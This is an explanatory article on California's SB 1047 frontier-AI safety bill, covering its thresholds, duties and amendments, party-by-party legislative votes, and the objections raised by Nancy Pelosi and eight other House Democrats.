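# How Democrats split over California's SB 1047 and the AI laws that followed

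## What SB 1047 would have required, and the possible lines of division over it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models, the largest and most capable general AI models of their time. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have required developers of frontier models to plan for and test against disasters such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model had helped to create, and it would have let the state sue developers that broke the rules.

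Democrats could decide the bill among themselves, since they held the governorship and 94 of the 120 seats in the legislature. They also held 40 of California's 52 seats in the US House of Representatives. Most Democrats in Sacramento supported the bill, but Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and eight other House Democrats from California opposed it, and the governor sided with them.

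Party membership alone cannot explain why Democrats disagreed with each other over SB 1047. The main division may instead have been between the AI industry and AI safety advocates, the people and groups who want binding rules against catastrophic risks from advanced AI, with Democrats and Republicans on both sides. Whether that is right depends partly on what the bill would have required, and of whom.

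### The bill's requirements

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". A new model was covered if its training both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on additional data, also created a covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the two operation counts by regulation. The dollar figures would have risen with inflation, and any other change to them would have required a new law.

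These were high thresholds for 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June, estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth as much computing. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the 10^26 figure matched one in President Biden's executive order on AI, and that Colorado had instead regulated AI by business sector or application. Newsom later vetoed the bill mainly because it regulated models by their size rather than their use.

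The disasters in question had a legal name, "critical harm". The definition covered:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- losses on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
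- other grave harms of comparable severity.

SB 1047 would not have held developers responsible for harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a chemistry textbook.

Under SB 1047, a company planning to spend $150 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, for example, would have had to meet several requirements before training began. It would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut down the training and every copy of the model under its control, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to describe the company's tests and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The company would have had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets, confidential information and public safety, and show the attorney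 general the full text on request.

Before release, the company would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record the tests so that others could repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, the company would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have signed an annual statement of compliance. The company would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident, such as the theft of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

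If the company had broken these rules and someone had died, or an imminent threat to public safety had arisen, the attorney general could have sought a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, here $15 million, and up to 30 percent, or $45 million, for a later violation. The attorney general could also have asked a court for damages, which the bill did not cap, and for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something.

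If the same model had an open-weight version, anyone could download, run and modify its trained parameters. A startup that spent $4 million fine-tuning that version to read medical records would not have counted as a developer or owed any of these duties, because it spent less than $10 million. A company that trained a new model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $80 million would also have owed none of them, because the cost was below the $100 million threshold. The committee's staff noted that if computing became cheap enough, dangerous models could fall below that threshold, and the legislature would have to return to the subject.

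The bill would also have barred developers from retaliating against employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who reported violations to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner. This protection would have covered warnings about models too small for the bill's other rules. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

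The bill also offered the industry CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster that would have given academic researchers and startups access to machines they could not afford. A 14-member consortium would have drawn up a plan for it by January 2026, but only if the legislature first set money aside.

### From the 2023 outline to the August 2024 amendments

Senator Scott Wiener first published the idea in September 2023 as SB 294, an "intent bill", which sets out a goal for discussion before the author fills in the legal text. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, from his office, outlined most of the later bill: safety plans for models above a certain level of computing power, a body to review the plans, strong liability, checks on cloud customers, and CalCompute. *California Senate Bill 294*, from the law firm Akin, noted that the outline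 did not define "frontier".

The first full text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), followed on 7 February 2024 and included a definition. The main terms then changed as follows.

| | February 2024 | June 2024, with the Assembly committee's amendments | August 2024, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Same as June |
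| Fine-tuned models covered | No separate threshold | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | Same, and over $10 million |
| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| State oversight | New Frontier Model Division | Division under a five-member board | Nine-member board, no division |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Mandatory from 2028 | Yearly from 2026 |

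Under the February text, developers would have had to judge, before training a model, whether they could reasonably exclude the possibility that it would have a hazardous capability. A developer that could, and certified this under penalty of perjury, would have been exempt from most of the bill's duties. The California Chamber of Commerce called a later version of this exemption a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model that does not yet exist. The Chamber overstated the problem when it said this stopped companies from training frontier models at all, since a developer without the exemption could still train under the safety rules. But the committee's staff agreed that the timing was confusing, and the June amendments removed the exemption. This met the objection and also brought every covered model under the full rules.

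Open-source developers had feared they might have to build an off switch into models that other people had already downloaded. The June amendments also addressed this concern by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control.

The largest concessions came in August, after requests from companies including Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models (TechRepublic, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*). Nathan Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsoring groups. Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division and gave its most important tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency. He also removed the perjury penalty, so the bill no longer created any new criminal liability.

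Two other August changes affected developers' liability. The first replaced "reasonable assurance," which sounds like a promise about results, with "reasonable care," the ordinary standard in American negligence law. Under that standard, a developer would have had to do what a reasonable person would have done in its place. The second change allowed the attorney general to seek civil penalties from a developer for a safety violation only if the violation caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. A court could still issue an injunction earlier, though under existing California law the state would have had to show a threat of irreparable injury.

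The final bill's text supports Calvin's account, though he had an interest in presenting the bill as moderate. Some of the August changes also made the bill stricter. Developers would have had to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports, which earlier versions of the bill required them to send only to the state, and the rules for auditors became binding.

This history helps distinguish opponents' motives. Anyone who objected only to the perjury penalty or the new agency had little reason to oppose the bill after 15 August, so those who still opposed it must have had other objections or other reasons.

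### How California counts votes

According to the California State Capitol Museum, an ordinary bill needs a majority of all the seats in each chamber, regardless of how many members vote. That is 41 of 80 in the Assembly and 21 of 40 in the Senate. If 40 Assembly members vote yes and the other 40 don't vote, the bill fails even though no one voted against it.

Not voting therefore hinders a bill as much as a "no" does, and legislators use it that way. CalMatters (2024), a news organization that covers California politics, examined more than a million votes that sitting legislators had cast since 2017. Democrats voted "no" less than 1 percent of the time and had no recorded vote 4.5 percent of the time. The figures for Republicans were 21 percent and about 12 percent. Bill Essayli, a Republican Assemblymember, described not voting as "a polite 'no'". Legislators can be punished for voting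 "no". Democratic leaders briefly took a committee seat from Assemblymember Jasmeet Bains, who had cast the only Democratic vote against one of Newsom's bills.

A blank in the voting record can also mean that a legislator was ill. The official record does not distinguish absence from abstention, as a second CalMatters (2024) analysis noted. That analysis counted 45 bills that died in the 2023–24 session because of missing votes. Assemblymember Liz Ortega, a Democrat from Hayward, was away for ten days in the last two weeks of the 2024 session because of surgery. Sabrina Cervantes, a Democrat from Corona, missed votes because she was ill after the Democratic National Convention that August. The Assembly voted on SB 1047 on 28 August, so a blank beside either name may have nothing to do with AI.

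SB 1047 began in the Senate, which passed it 32–1 in May. The Assembly amended it substantially before passing it, so senators had to vote again on whether to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. Concurrence on an ordinary bill takes the same majority as passage, according to the California Globe, a news site.

Overriding a governor's veto takes two-thirds of the seats in each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. Democrats held 62 Assembly seats and 32 Senate seats after the 2022 elections, and they could have overridden Newsom without Republican votes even after Senator Marie Alvarado-Gil became a Republican in August 2024. The final votes on the bill were 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate, so an override would have needed six more votes in the Assembly. But the California Budget & Policy Center, a research group, describes overrides as "extremely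 rare", so the lack of one is weak evidence that Democrats were divided over this bill in particular.

### What each explanation predicts

Some safety advocates worried early on that catastrophic risk from AI would become a partisan issue, as climate change had. Politicians would then adopt their party's position, and a law might last only as long as its party's majority. The issue was not partisan in California at first. In 2018 the legislature adopted a resolution by Kevin Kiley, a Republican Assemblymember, that endorsed the Asilomar Principles, a set of guidelines from a 2017 conference of AI researchers and other scholars. One of the principles is that AI's risks are potentially catastrophic or existential. Six years later LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, a page on a bill-tracking site, labeled SB 1047 a "Partisan Bill (Democrat 4-0)", but this meant only that its four authors were all Democrats.

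The **party hypothesis** is that positions followed party membership, with Democrats voting for the bill and Republicans against it. This is hard to test because Democrats in Sacramento vote yes on nearly everything that reaches them, so a solid Democratic vote would be weak evidence of their views on AI. Departures from that habit would be more informative. At the average rates that CalMatters found, about three of the Assembly's 62 Democrats would have no recorded vote on a given bill, and usually none would vote "no". Those averages include routine bills and committee votes, so they are only a rough baseline, but a much larger number of missing votes or even a few "no" votes would be evidence against the hypothesis.

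The **industry hypothesis** is that people took positions based on how close they were to the AI industry or to safety advocates, regardless of party. If it is right, both parties should split, with politicians who have received campaign money from AI companies or have long working relationships with them opposing the bill more often than party colleagues who don't. The companies should also stand together against the safety advocates. The lineup in June 2024 fits this hypothesis, as the committee's staff listed three advocacy groups as sponsors and trade associations such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress as opponents.

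Trade associations do not speak for every company, however, and the companies had different things to lose. Staff thought that the required risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. A company that actually ran those tests would have spent less to comply than a competitor that did not, and a company that released open weights had separate worries about liability. If the companies divided, the hypothesis would need to be narrower, because it could not treat the industry as one side. It also needs evidence, independent of the vote, that a politician was close to the industry, since inferring closeness from opposition to the bill would be circular.

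Geography might also explain the split. Legislators defend the employers in their districts, so the **district** explanation predicts that members of both parties would oppose the bill if they represented places where AI companies and their investors are concentrated. San Francisco fits this explanation poorly, since Wiener, who wrote the bill, and Pelosi, who opposed it, both represented the city.

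Another possible dividing line is **faction**. Democrats who generally favor regulating business would support the bill, and business-friendly moderates would oppose it, much as they might on labor or housing. A prominent progressive opposing the bill, or a bloc of moderates supporting it, would be evidence against this explanation.

The **level of government** might matter more than any of these. Members of Congress have reason to want AI rules made in Washington, while state legislators have seen Congress fail to make them. If this is the main division, federal politicians of both parties should oppose state bills, and state politicians of both parties should defend them. The test is whether House members who opposed SB 1047 because the subject belonged to Congress also support similar duties in a federal bill and are open to preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law.

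Finally, people may have disagreed about the **evidence**. The committee's staff thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4, then among the best models, could cause a critical harm. SB 1047 relied on a prediction about what later models would be able to do, and a politician with no industry ties could think it premature to legislate on that basis. If this explanation is right, independent scientists would also have split, and opponents would come around as the evidence of danger grew, or accept a law that mainly required developers to disclose what they were doing.

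The explanations overlap. A moderate House Democrat from Silicon Valley with technology donors fits nearly all of them, so that politician's opposition would not help distinguish between them. Comparisons that hold some factors constant are more useful, such as between two Democrats from the same city who disagreed, or between a governor's veto of a bill one year and the same governor's signing of a weaker one the next.

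## The votes in the California legislature, by party

The Senate held a floor vote on SB 1047 in May 2024, the Assembly held one on 28 August, and the Senate voted again the next day on whether to accept the Assembly's amendments. Democrats cast nearly all the votes in favor each time. In the Assembly they also cast seven of the 16 votes against.

| Vote | Result | Democrats: aye | no | not voting | Republicans: aye | no | not voting |
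|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, 21 May | 32–1 | 30 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Assembly, 28 August | 48–16 | 46 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Senate concurrence, 29 August | 30–9 | 29 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

The names for the Assembly vote come from the California State Assembly's official record, the *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). The Assembly had 79 members that day because one of its 80 seats was vacant. Party labels and the names for the Senate's May vote come from CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's yearly record of how legislators voted on bills it cared about. The Chamber opposed SB 1047.

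Two Republican senators, Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh and Scott Wilk, voted for the bill in May, and Shannon Grove cast the only vote against it. The two Democrats who did not vote were Ben Allen, who was absent, and Marie Alvarado-Gil. She became a Republican in August, so CalChamber's list, published in October, labels her a Republican for the whole year. The table uses each senator's party on the day of the vote. Counting her as a Republican would only move one senator from the Democrats' "not voting" column to the Republicans'.

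In the Senate's 30–9 concurrence vote, Josh Becker, who represented part of Silicon Valley and had voted for the bill in May, was the only Democrat to vote no. One Republican voted aye. The Senate then had 31 Democrats and nine Republicans, so the other eight Republicans must have voted no, and one Democrat must not have voted.

Senate Republicans had therefore become more opposed to the bill over the summer. Five of the eight had not voted in May, and at least one of the bill's two Republican supporters changed sides. Wiener's amendments in that time are unlikely to explain the shift, since most of them were concessions to the bill's opponents.

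The committee votes also became more partisan. LegiScan's *Votes* lists the earlier ones:

- Senate Judiciary, 2 April: 9–0, with two members not voting;
- Senate Governmental Organization, 23 April: 11–0, with five not voting;
- Senate Appropriations, 16 May: 5–0, with two not voting;
- Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection, 18 June: 8–0, with three not voting;
- Assembly Judiciary, 2 July: 9–1, with two not voting.

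Up to July, the bill had drawn one "no" vote in five committee votes and one on the Senate floor. In mid-August the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed it 11–3, along party lines, according to KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*. Wiener told KQED that he had made the August amendments largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom, but they did not win over the committee's Republicans.

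### From 41–9 to 48–16 in the Assembly

Steve Bennett, a Democrat from Ventura, presented the bill to the Assembly on Wiener's behalf. He called it "a close bill" and a light touch that only made companies do their own due diligence, according to CalMatters' transcript. That description understated the bill, which required yearly outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

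Four more members spoke, all in favor. Jim Wood, a Democrat from Healdsburg, said lobbyists had urged some members to wait for the federal government. He countered that California had restricted surprise medical bills five years before Congress did. Al Muratsuchi, another Democrat, had asked one of the bill's sponsors whether it would drive AI developers out of the state, but decided to support it because Congress had failed to act. Rick Chavez Zbur, also a Democrat, read aloud the definition of critical harm. The only Republican speaker, Devon Mathis, said it was time for "big tech" to follow some kind of rule.

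Nobody spoke against the bill, so the members who voted no left no reasons in the debate.

Wood, who was presiding by the time of the vote, called eight times for members to vote before closing the roll. SB 942, another AI bill, had needed three calls less than an hour earlier. The result for SB 1047 was 41–9, with 41 votes the minimum for passage. News reports that day, including Ghaffary's *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing 'severe harm'* (2024), used this figure.

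Assembly members can add or change their votes later in the day as long as the outcome stays the same, so a low first count is weak evidence of reluctance. SB 910, a courts bill that nobody opposed, stood at 42–0 when its roll closed that afternoon and finished at 76–0.

The later votes are more informative. After the roll closed, SB 910 gained 34 ayes and no noes, whereas SB 1047 gained seven ayes and seven noes, and 15 members never voted on SB 1047. Some of the late supporters may also have been unwilling to cast a deciding vote. On SB 399, a labor bill that passed the Assembly two days later, CalChamber identified eight Democrats who waited until the bill had the 41 votes it needed before adding their own. The Journal lists names alphabetically, so it cannot show whether anyone did the same on SB 1047.

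A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gave a third set of figures, a "bipartisan 49-15 vote". The office published it on the day of the vote, while members could still change the totals. After the Assembly finished its business that evening, Wendy Carrillo, a Democrat from Los Angeles, switched from "aye" to "not voting", which reduced the ayes from 49 to 48. The noes rose from 15 to 16, probably because another member added a no after Wiener's office had counted.

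### How far the Assembly divided by party

A simple measure of party division is the percentage of Democrats who vote aye minus the percentage of Republicans who do. This party gap is 100 points if every Democrat votes aye and every Republican votes no, and zero if the two parties support a bill at the same rate.

Among members who voted on SB 1047, 46 of 53 Democrats (87 percent) and 2 of 11 Republicans (18 percent) supported it.

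That calculation leaves out missing votes, which also hindered the bill. When a legislator doesn't vote on a bill CalChamber opposes, CalChamber counts that as a vote for its own position unless the legislator was absent for the day. Bill Essayli, the Republican who described not voting as "a polite 'no'", did not vote on SB 1047.

If every missing vote counts as opposition, support falls to 46 of 62 Democrats (74 percent) and 2 of 17 Republicans (12 percent), and the gap narrows to 62 points. The Assembly had excused two of the Democrats who did not vote, Sabrina Cervantes and Liz Ortega, because they were ill. Excluding them, Democratic support is 77 percent and the gap is 65 points.

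Party was thus a good but far from complete guide to the vote. Predicting an aye from every Democrat and a no from every Republican would have been correct for 55 of the 64 members who voted. Predicting an aye from everyone would have been correct for 48, so knowing members' parties would have prevented seven of 16 mistakes.

The opposition was also less Republican than it appears from the totals. Of the 31 members who did not vote aye, 16 were Democrats and 15 were Republicans. Excluding the two Democrats who were ill leaves 14 Democrats.

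In the Senate, the gap between the parties grew from 33 points in May to 86 in August, counting only votes cast, but the May figure is based on only three Republican votes. If missing votes count as opposition, the gap grew from 69 points to 82.

In the Assembly, nine Democrats had no recorded vote and seven voted no. At their average rates, about three would have had no recorded vote and none would have voted no. Other votes from the same day are a fairer comparison than these averages.

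The number of Democratic noes on SB 1047 was unusual. The Assembly had already voted on more than 50 bills that day, and none had drawn more than three Democratic noes. Seven Democrats who were present did not vote on SB 1047, but that was not unusual for a contested bill. Five had done the same earlier that afternoon on SB 1337, an elections bill that passed 55–17, with every aye from a Democrat and every no from a Republican.

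The votes mostly followed party lines. Most Democrats, including the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, voted for the bill, and 15 of the 17 Republicans withheld their support. Party affiliation does not explain why seven Democrats openly opposed it.

### Other AI bills of the 2024 session

Three other AI bills help show whether SB 1047 was unusually partisan.

SB 942, by Becker, required companies with large generative AI systems to label AI-generated content and provide a tool for detecting it. AB 2655 dealt with election deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic images or recordings. LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's desk* describes legislation from that week requiring large online platforms to remove such material. AB 2930, by Democrat Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required the makers and users of automated decision tools to assess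 the tools' effects every year. It passed the Assembly in May but never reached a Senate floor vote.

| Assembly vote | Democrats, aye–no | Republicans, aye–no | Party gap, votes cast | Party gap, not voting counted as opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 942, 28 August | 58–0 | 15–0 | 0 | 5 |
| SB 1047, 28 August | 46–7 | 2–9 | 69 | 62 |
| AB 2930, 21 May | 50–0 | 0–14 | 100 | 81 |
| AB 2655, 28 August | 59–0 | 0–8 | 100 | 95 |

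(For AB 2930, CalChamber names 13 Republicans among the 14 noes. The other was probably Vince Fong, a Republican who left for Congress shortly afterwards and so does not appear in its list.)

SB 1047 was far more partisan than SB 942 but less so than the other two bills. The parties had no fixed positions on regulating AI in general. Republicans accepted labels on AI-generated content but opposed the bills on election material and automated decisions. The same afternoon that they accepted the labels, they joined a 75–0 vote for SB 926, which made it a crime to distribute certain sexually explicit AI-generated images.

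SB 1047 was the only bill in the table that any Democrat voted against, and the only one of the three contested bills that any Republican supported. Both parties split over it, as the industry hypothesis predicts, though only two Republicans, Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted for it.

### The Democrats who withheld their votes

Seven Assembly Democrats voted no on SB 1047, and another seven were present that day but have no recorded vote on it. The table shows how often each sided with CalChamber on the other bills it tracked in 2024, a rough measure of friendliness to business, and how each voted on AB 2930, which CalChamber also opposed. The CalChamber measure leaves out SB 1047 because including it would make the bill's opponents look more business-friendly by definition.

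| Democrat | Area represented | SB 1047 | Sided with CalChamber on other bills | AB 2930 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jasmeet Bains | Kern County | No | 5 of 8 | Not voting |
| Jacqui Irwin | Thousand Oaks | No | 7 of 10 | Aye |
| Evan Low | Campbell, in Silicon Valley | No | 3 of 8 | Aye |
| Kevin McCarty | Sacramento | No | 2 of 9 | Aye |
| Cottie Petrie-Norris | Irvine | No | 7 of 9 | Aye |
| Luz Rivas | San Fernando Valley | No | 3 of 7 | Not voting |
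| Avelino Valencia | Anaheim | No | 5 of 9 | Not voting |
| Tasha Boerner | Encinitas | Not voting | 3 of 8 | Aye |
| Wendy Carrillo | Los Angeles | Not voting | 4 of 12 | Aye |
| Corey Jackson | Riverside County | Not voting | 3 of 8 | Aye |
| Stephanie Nguyen | Elk Grove | Not voting | 5 of 7 | Aye |
| Sharon Quirk-Silva | Fullerton | Not voting | 3 of 8 | Aye |
| Freddie Rodriguez | Pomona | Not voting | 7 of 9 | Not voting |
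| Carlos Villapudua | Stockton | Not voting | 5 of 8 | Aye |

Faction explains some of the split. As a group, the seven Democrats who voted no on SB 1047 sided with CalChamber on 53 percent of the other bills. The seven who did not vote sided with it on 50 percent, and the 46 who supported SB 1047 did so on 41 percent.

A difference of about ten points is modest, with large exceptions in both directions. McCarty rarely sided with business but voted no. Blanca Rubio voted aye, though she agreed with CalChamber on eight of nine other bills, more than any other Assembly Democrat. The numbers are also small, and members did not all vote on the same bills because some votes took place in committee.

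The votes on AB 2930 are stronger evidence that this was not an ordinary dispute over business regulation. CalChamber warned that AB 2930 would affect businesses of every size in every industry, while SB 1047 applied only to a few very large AI developers. A Democrat who disliked burdens on business had more reason to oppose AB 2930, but ten of the 14 voted for it, including four of the seven who later voted no on SB 1047.

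The Democrats who voted against SB 1047 supported other AI regulation, so their objection was to something particular to that bill. All seven who voted no in the Assembly voted for AB 2655 the same day, and six of them voted for SB 942. McCarty had presented SB 926 to the Assembly that afternoon. In the Senate, Becker wrote SB 942 and voted against SB 1047 the day after the Assembly passed both.

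**District** explains few of the noes. Low and Becker fit this explanation, since both represented parts of Silicon Valley. But the two Assembly members from San Francisco, Matt Haney and Phil Ting, voted for the bill. So did Ash Kalra of San Jose, Diane Papan of San Mateo and Marc Berman, whose district included Google's home city, Mountain View. The other six Assembly Democrats who voted no came from outside the Bay Area, some from as far away as Anaheim and Irvine. If legislators had mainly been protecting local AI employers, most of the noes would have come from the Bay Area.

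The **industry hypothesis** fits the pattern better, because companies can lobby a member from Anaheim as easily as one from Palo Alto. Wood's remark confirms that lobbyists had argued against the bill to members. The hypothesis would also explain why Democrats split over SB 1047 but not AB 2930, if AI companies and their investors fought SB 1047 much harder.

But the roll calls alone cannot establish this. A proper test would compare the 14 Democrats with the 46 supporters on, for example, campaign donations from AI companies or meetings with the companies' lobbyists. Safety advocates also lobbied, and the only meeting with a lobbyist mentioned in the debate was Muratsuchi's conversation with a sponsor.

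Running for Congress may have influenced a few members' votes. Low and Luz Rivas were running that fall for the seats of Anna Eshoo and Tony Cárdenas, two of the House Democrats who opposed the bill. They may have shared the view that the federal government should regulate AI, or wanted to avoid disagreeing with the people they hoped to succeed. But Laura Friedman, another Assembly Democrat running for the House, voted aye.

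The supporters' speeches fit this explanation better than the no votes do. Bennett, Wood, Zbur and Muratsuchi all argued that California had to act because Congress would not, an argument one would expect from state legislators. Most of their Democratic colleagues voted with them.

Opponents may have disagreed with supporters about the evidence, but this explanation is the hardest to assess because the opponents did not speak. It could explain the contrast with the other AI bills, since deepfakes and biased decision tools were already causing harm in 2024, while SB 1047 addressed disasters that had not happened.

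The speeches give some reason to doubt that many members had judged the evidence themselves. Wood admitted that he knew "very little" about AI, and Muratsuchi admitted that he did not fully understand it. Muratsuchi had taken notice when one of the field's founders warned of a threat to all of humanity. Members like these probably based their decisions less on the technical case than on whose account of it they trusted.

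## Nancy Pelosi and eight House Democrats against the bill

In August 2024, nine California Democrats in the US House of Representatives publicly opposed SB 1047 while it was waiting for its final votes in the state legislature. Members of Congress have no vote on California's bills and seldom comment on them.

### The letters of August 2024

Zoe Lofgren, who represented San Jose, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. She was the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, which has jurisdiction over AI. She said in the letter that she rarely gave her views on state legislation and had not expected this bill to move quickly (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She asked the legislature to set it aside for further study.

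Wiener replied on 11 August that he had not known of her concerns until the letter arrived. He found the remark about speed puzzling, since he had published his outline almost a year earlier and the bill had since passed five committees and the Senate. Two days later Ro Khanna, another Silicon Valley Democrat, issued a statement. He worried that the bill might not work and might punish developers, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

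On 15 August, eight House Democrats asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* names all eight.

| Signer | District | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Zoe Lofgren | 18th | San Jose |
| Anna Eshoo | 16th | Palo Alto |
| Ro Khanna | 17th | Santa Clara |
| Scott Peters | 50th | San Diego |
| Tony Cárdenas | 29th | San Fernando Valley |
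| Ami Bera | 6th | Sacramento area |
| Nanette Barragán | 44th | Southern Los Angeles County |
| Lou Correa | 46th | Santa Ana and Anaheim |

Of California's 40 House Democrats, 32 did not sign the letter. They included Pelosi, who represented the 11th district, in San Francisco, and published her own statement on 16 August. She called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and "more harmful than helpful", and noted that Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna had also expressed concerns, as TechCrunch's *Nancy Pelosi criticizes California AI bill as 'ill-informed'* reported. The other 31 members' silence does not mean that they supported the bill.

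On the day of the eight signers' letter, the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with Wiener's largest concessions. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) therefore wrote again on 19 August, this time to Robert Rivas, the Assembly's speaker. They acknowledged the improvements but still asked the legislature to reject the bill. Pelosi repeated her criticism on 29 August, the day after the Assembly vote. The other six signers did not join the second letter, so the first is evidence only of their views on the earlier text.

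### Whether developers could do the required tests

Lofgren's main objection was that the science of AI safety was too young to support the bill's requirements. She wrote that no standardized evaluation let developers determine with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm. She also said companies would have to follow guidance that industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, had not yet written.

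Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group and one of the bill's sponsors, answered the House members in an open letter, *Setting the Record Straight*, by its political director, Sunny Gandhi. Gandhi wrote that NIST had published guidance in July and that the bill did not oblige anyone to follow it. Gandhi was right about the obligation, since the bill's final text only required developers to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from NIST and other reputable bodies. But Lofgren had a point about whether the guidance existed. Wiener acknowledged in his own reply that the July document was a draft.

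The harder question was whether a law should require tests that scientists had not agreed on. Wiener and Gandhi pointed out that the largest developers had already promised the White House to do this kind of testing. Those promises did not settle the question, because a company takes less risk by making a promise than by accepting a legal duty.

Under the final bill, a court deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care would have considered how its safety protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. This reduced the risk, because a company that used the best tests available would have had a strong argument in its defense, even if those tests were crude. The change made the duty fairer to developers but did not make the tests any better at finding dangers, which was the other half of Lofgren's objection.

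Lofgren and Eshoo still considered AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" after the amendments. They cited a statistical paper disputing the idea that language models suddenly gain new abilities as they grow. That paper gives their case little support, because if abilities improve gradually, a developer has a better chance of noticing a dangerous one in advance, and testing becomes more useful.

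### Present harms and predicted ones

Lofgren wrote that the bill was skewed toward hypothetical risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses. The eight signers made the same complaint to Newsom.

Wiener thought this reflected a difference between the two legislatures. Congress often combines many proposals on a subject into one large bill, whereas California usually considers them separately. He listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature, including measures on deepfakes and automated decisions, and said about 30 of the session's 50 or more AI bills were still under consideration. He added that some of the technology companies opposing SB 1047 opposed those bills too. Gandhi agreed that SB 1047 did not address immediate harms but said California needed both kinds of law.

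The legislature's record supports Wiener. Newsom signed 17 AI-related bills that year, including ones on deepfakes and labeling, according to a lawyer quoted in Roll Call. SB 1047 left out present harms because other bills covered many of them.

Lofgren also claimed that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. On this point, Wiener cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. Wiener also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified biological weapons as a potential threat from their models.

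Gandhi went further and wrote that critical harms were "no longer purely hypothetical". Among other examples, Gandhi cited a study in which researchers modified GPT-4 into a system with rudimentary web-hacking abilities. Those abilities fell far short of a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage, the bill's threshold. The evidence in 2024 supported a prediction about later models. Lofgren considered that too weak a basis for legal duties, while the sponsors thought waiting for proof would be reckless.

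In their second letter, Lofgren and Eshoo proposed federal controls on the physical tools needed to make biological and other weapons as a different way to prevent attacks with them. They argued that a California law could not stop someone in another state from modifying a model and posting it online, where Californians could download it.

They were probably right about that person, who would have had no duties under the bill if the modification was cheap. But the bill's main duties applied to the company that trained the original model. Before release, that company would have had to consider what others might do to the model, including removing its safeguards. Controls on laboratory equipment would not address cyberattacks, which the bill also covered.

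### Open-weight models and the shutdown rule

Larger companies have released the weights of advanced models, so many small companies can use models they could not afford to train. Lofgren feared that the bill would end these releases. Her two claims about the bill concerned shutting models down and liability, and the first led to the clearest factual dispute in the exchange.

Lofgren wrote that the bill would require developers to add "kill switches" that could turn their AI systems off at any time, and that no entrepreneur would build a product on a system its developer could switch off. Wiener called this inaccurate and replied that a developer had to be able to shut down only the models in its own possession, not models it had released as open source.

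The final text supports Wiener's claim. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of any covered model or derivative "controlled by a developer". An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so the rule would not have covered a copy that a startup had downloaded and was running itself.

Lofgren's reading had some basis in earlier drafts. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes a June amendment meant to exempt openly licensed models. Later that month, the definition before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still listed "a covered model" without saying who had to control it, though it limited the rule for derivatives. The committee's staff nevertheless read it as covering only models that developers controlled. Seven weeks before Lofgren sent her letter, they wrote that the open-source community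 could "rest easy."

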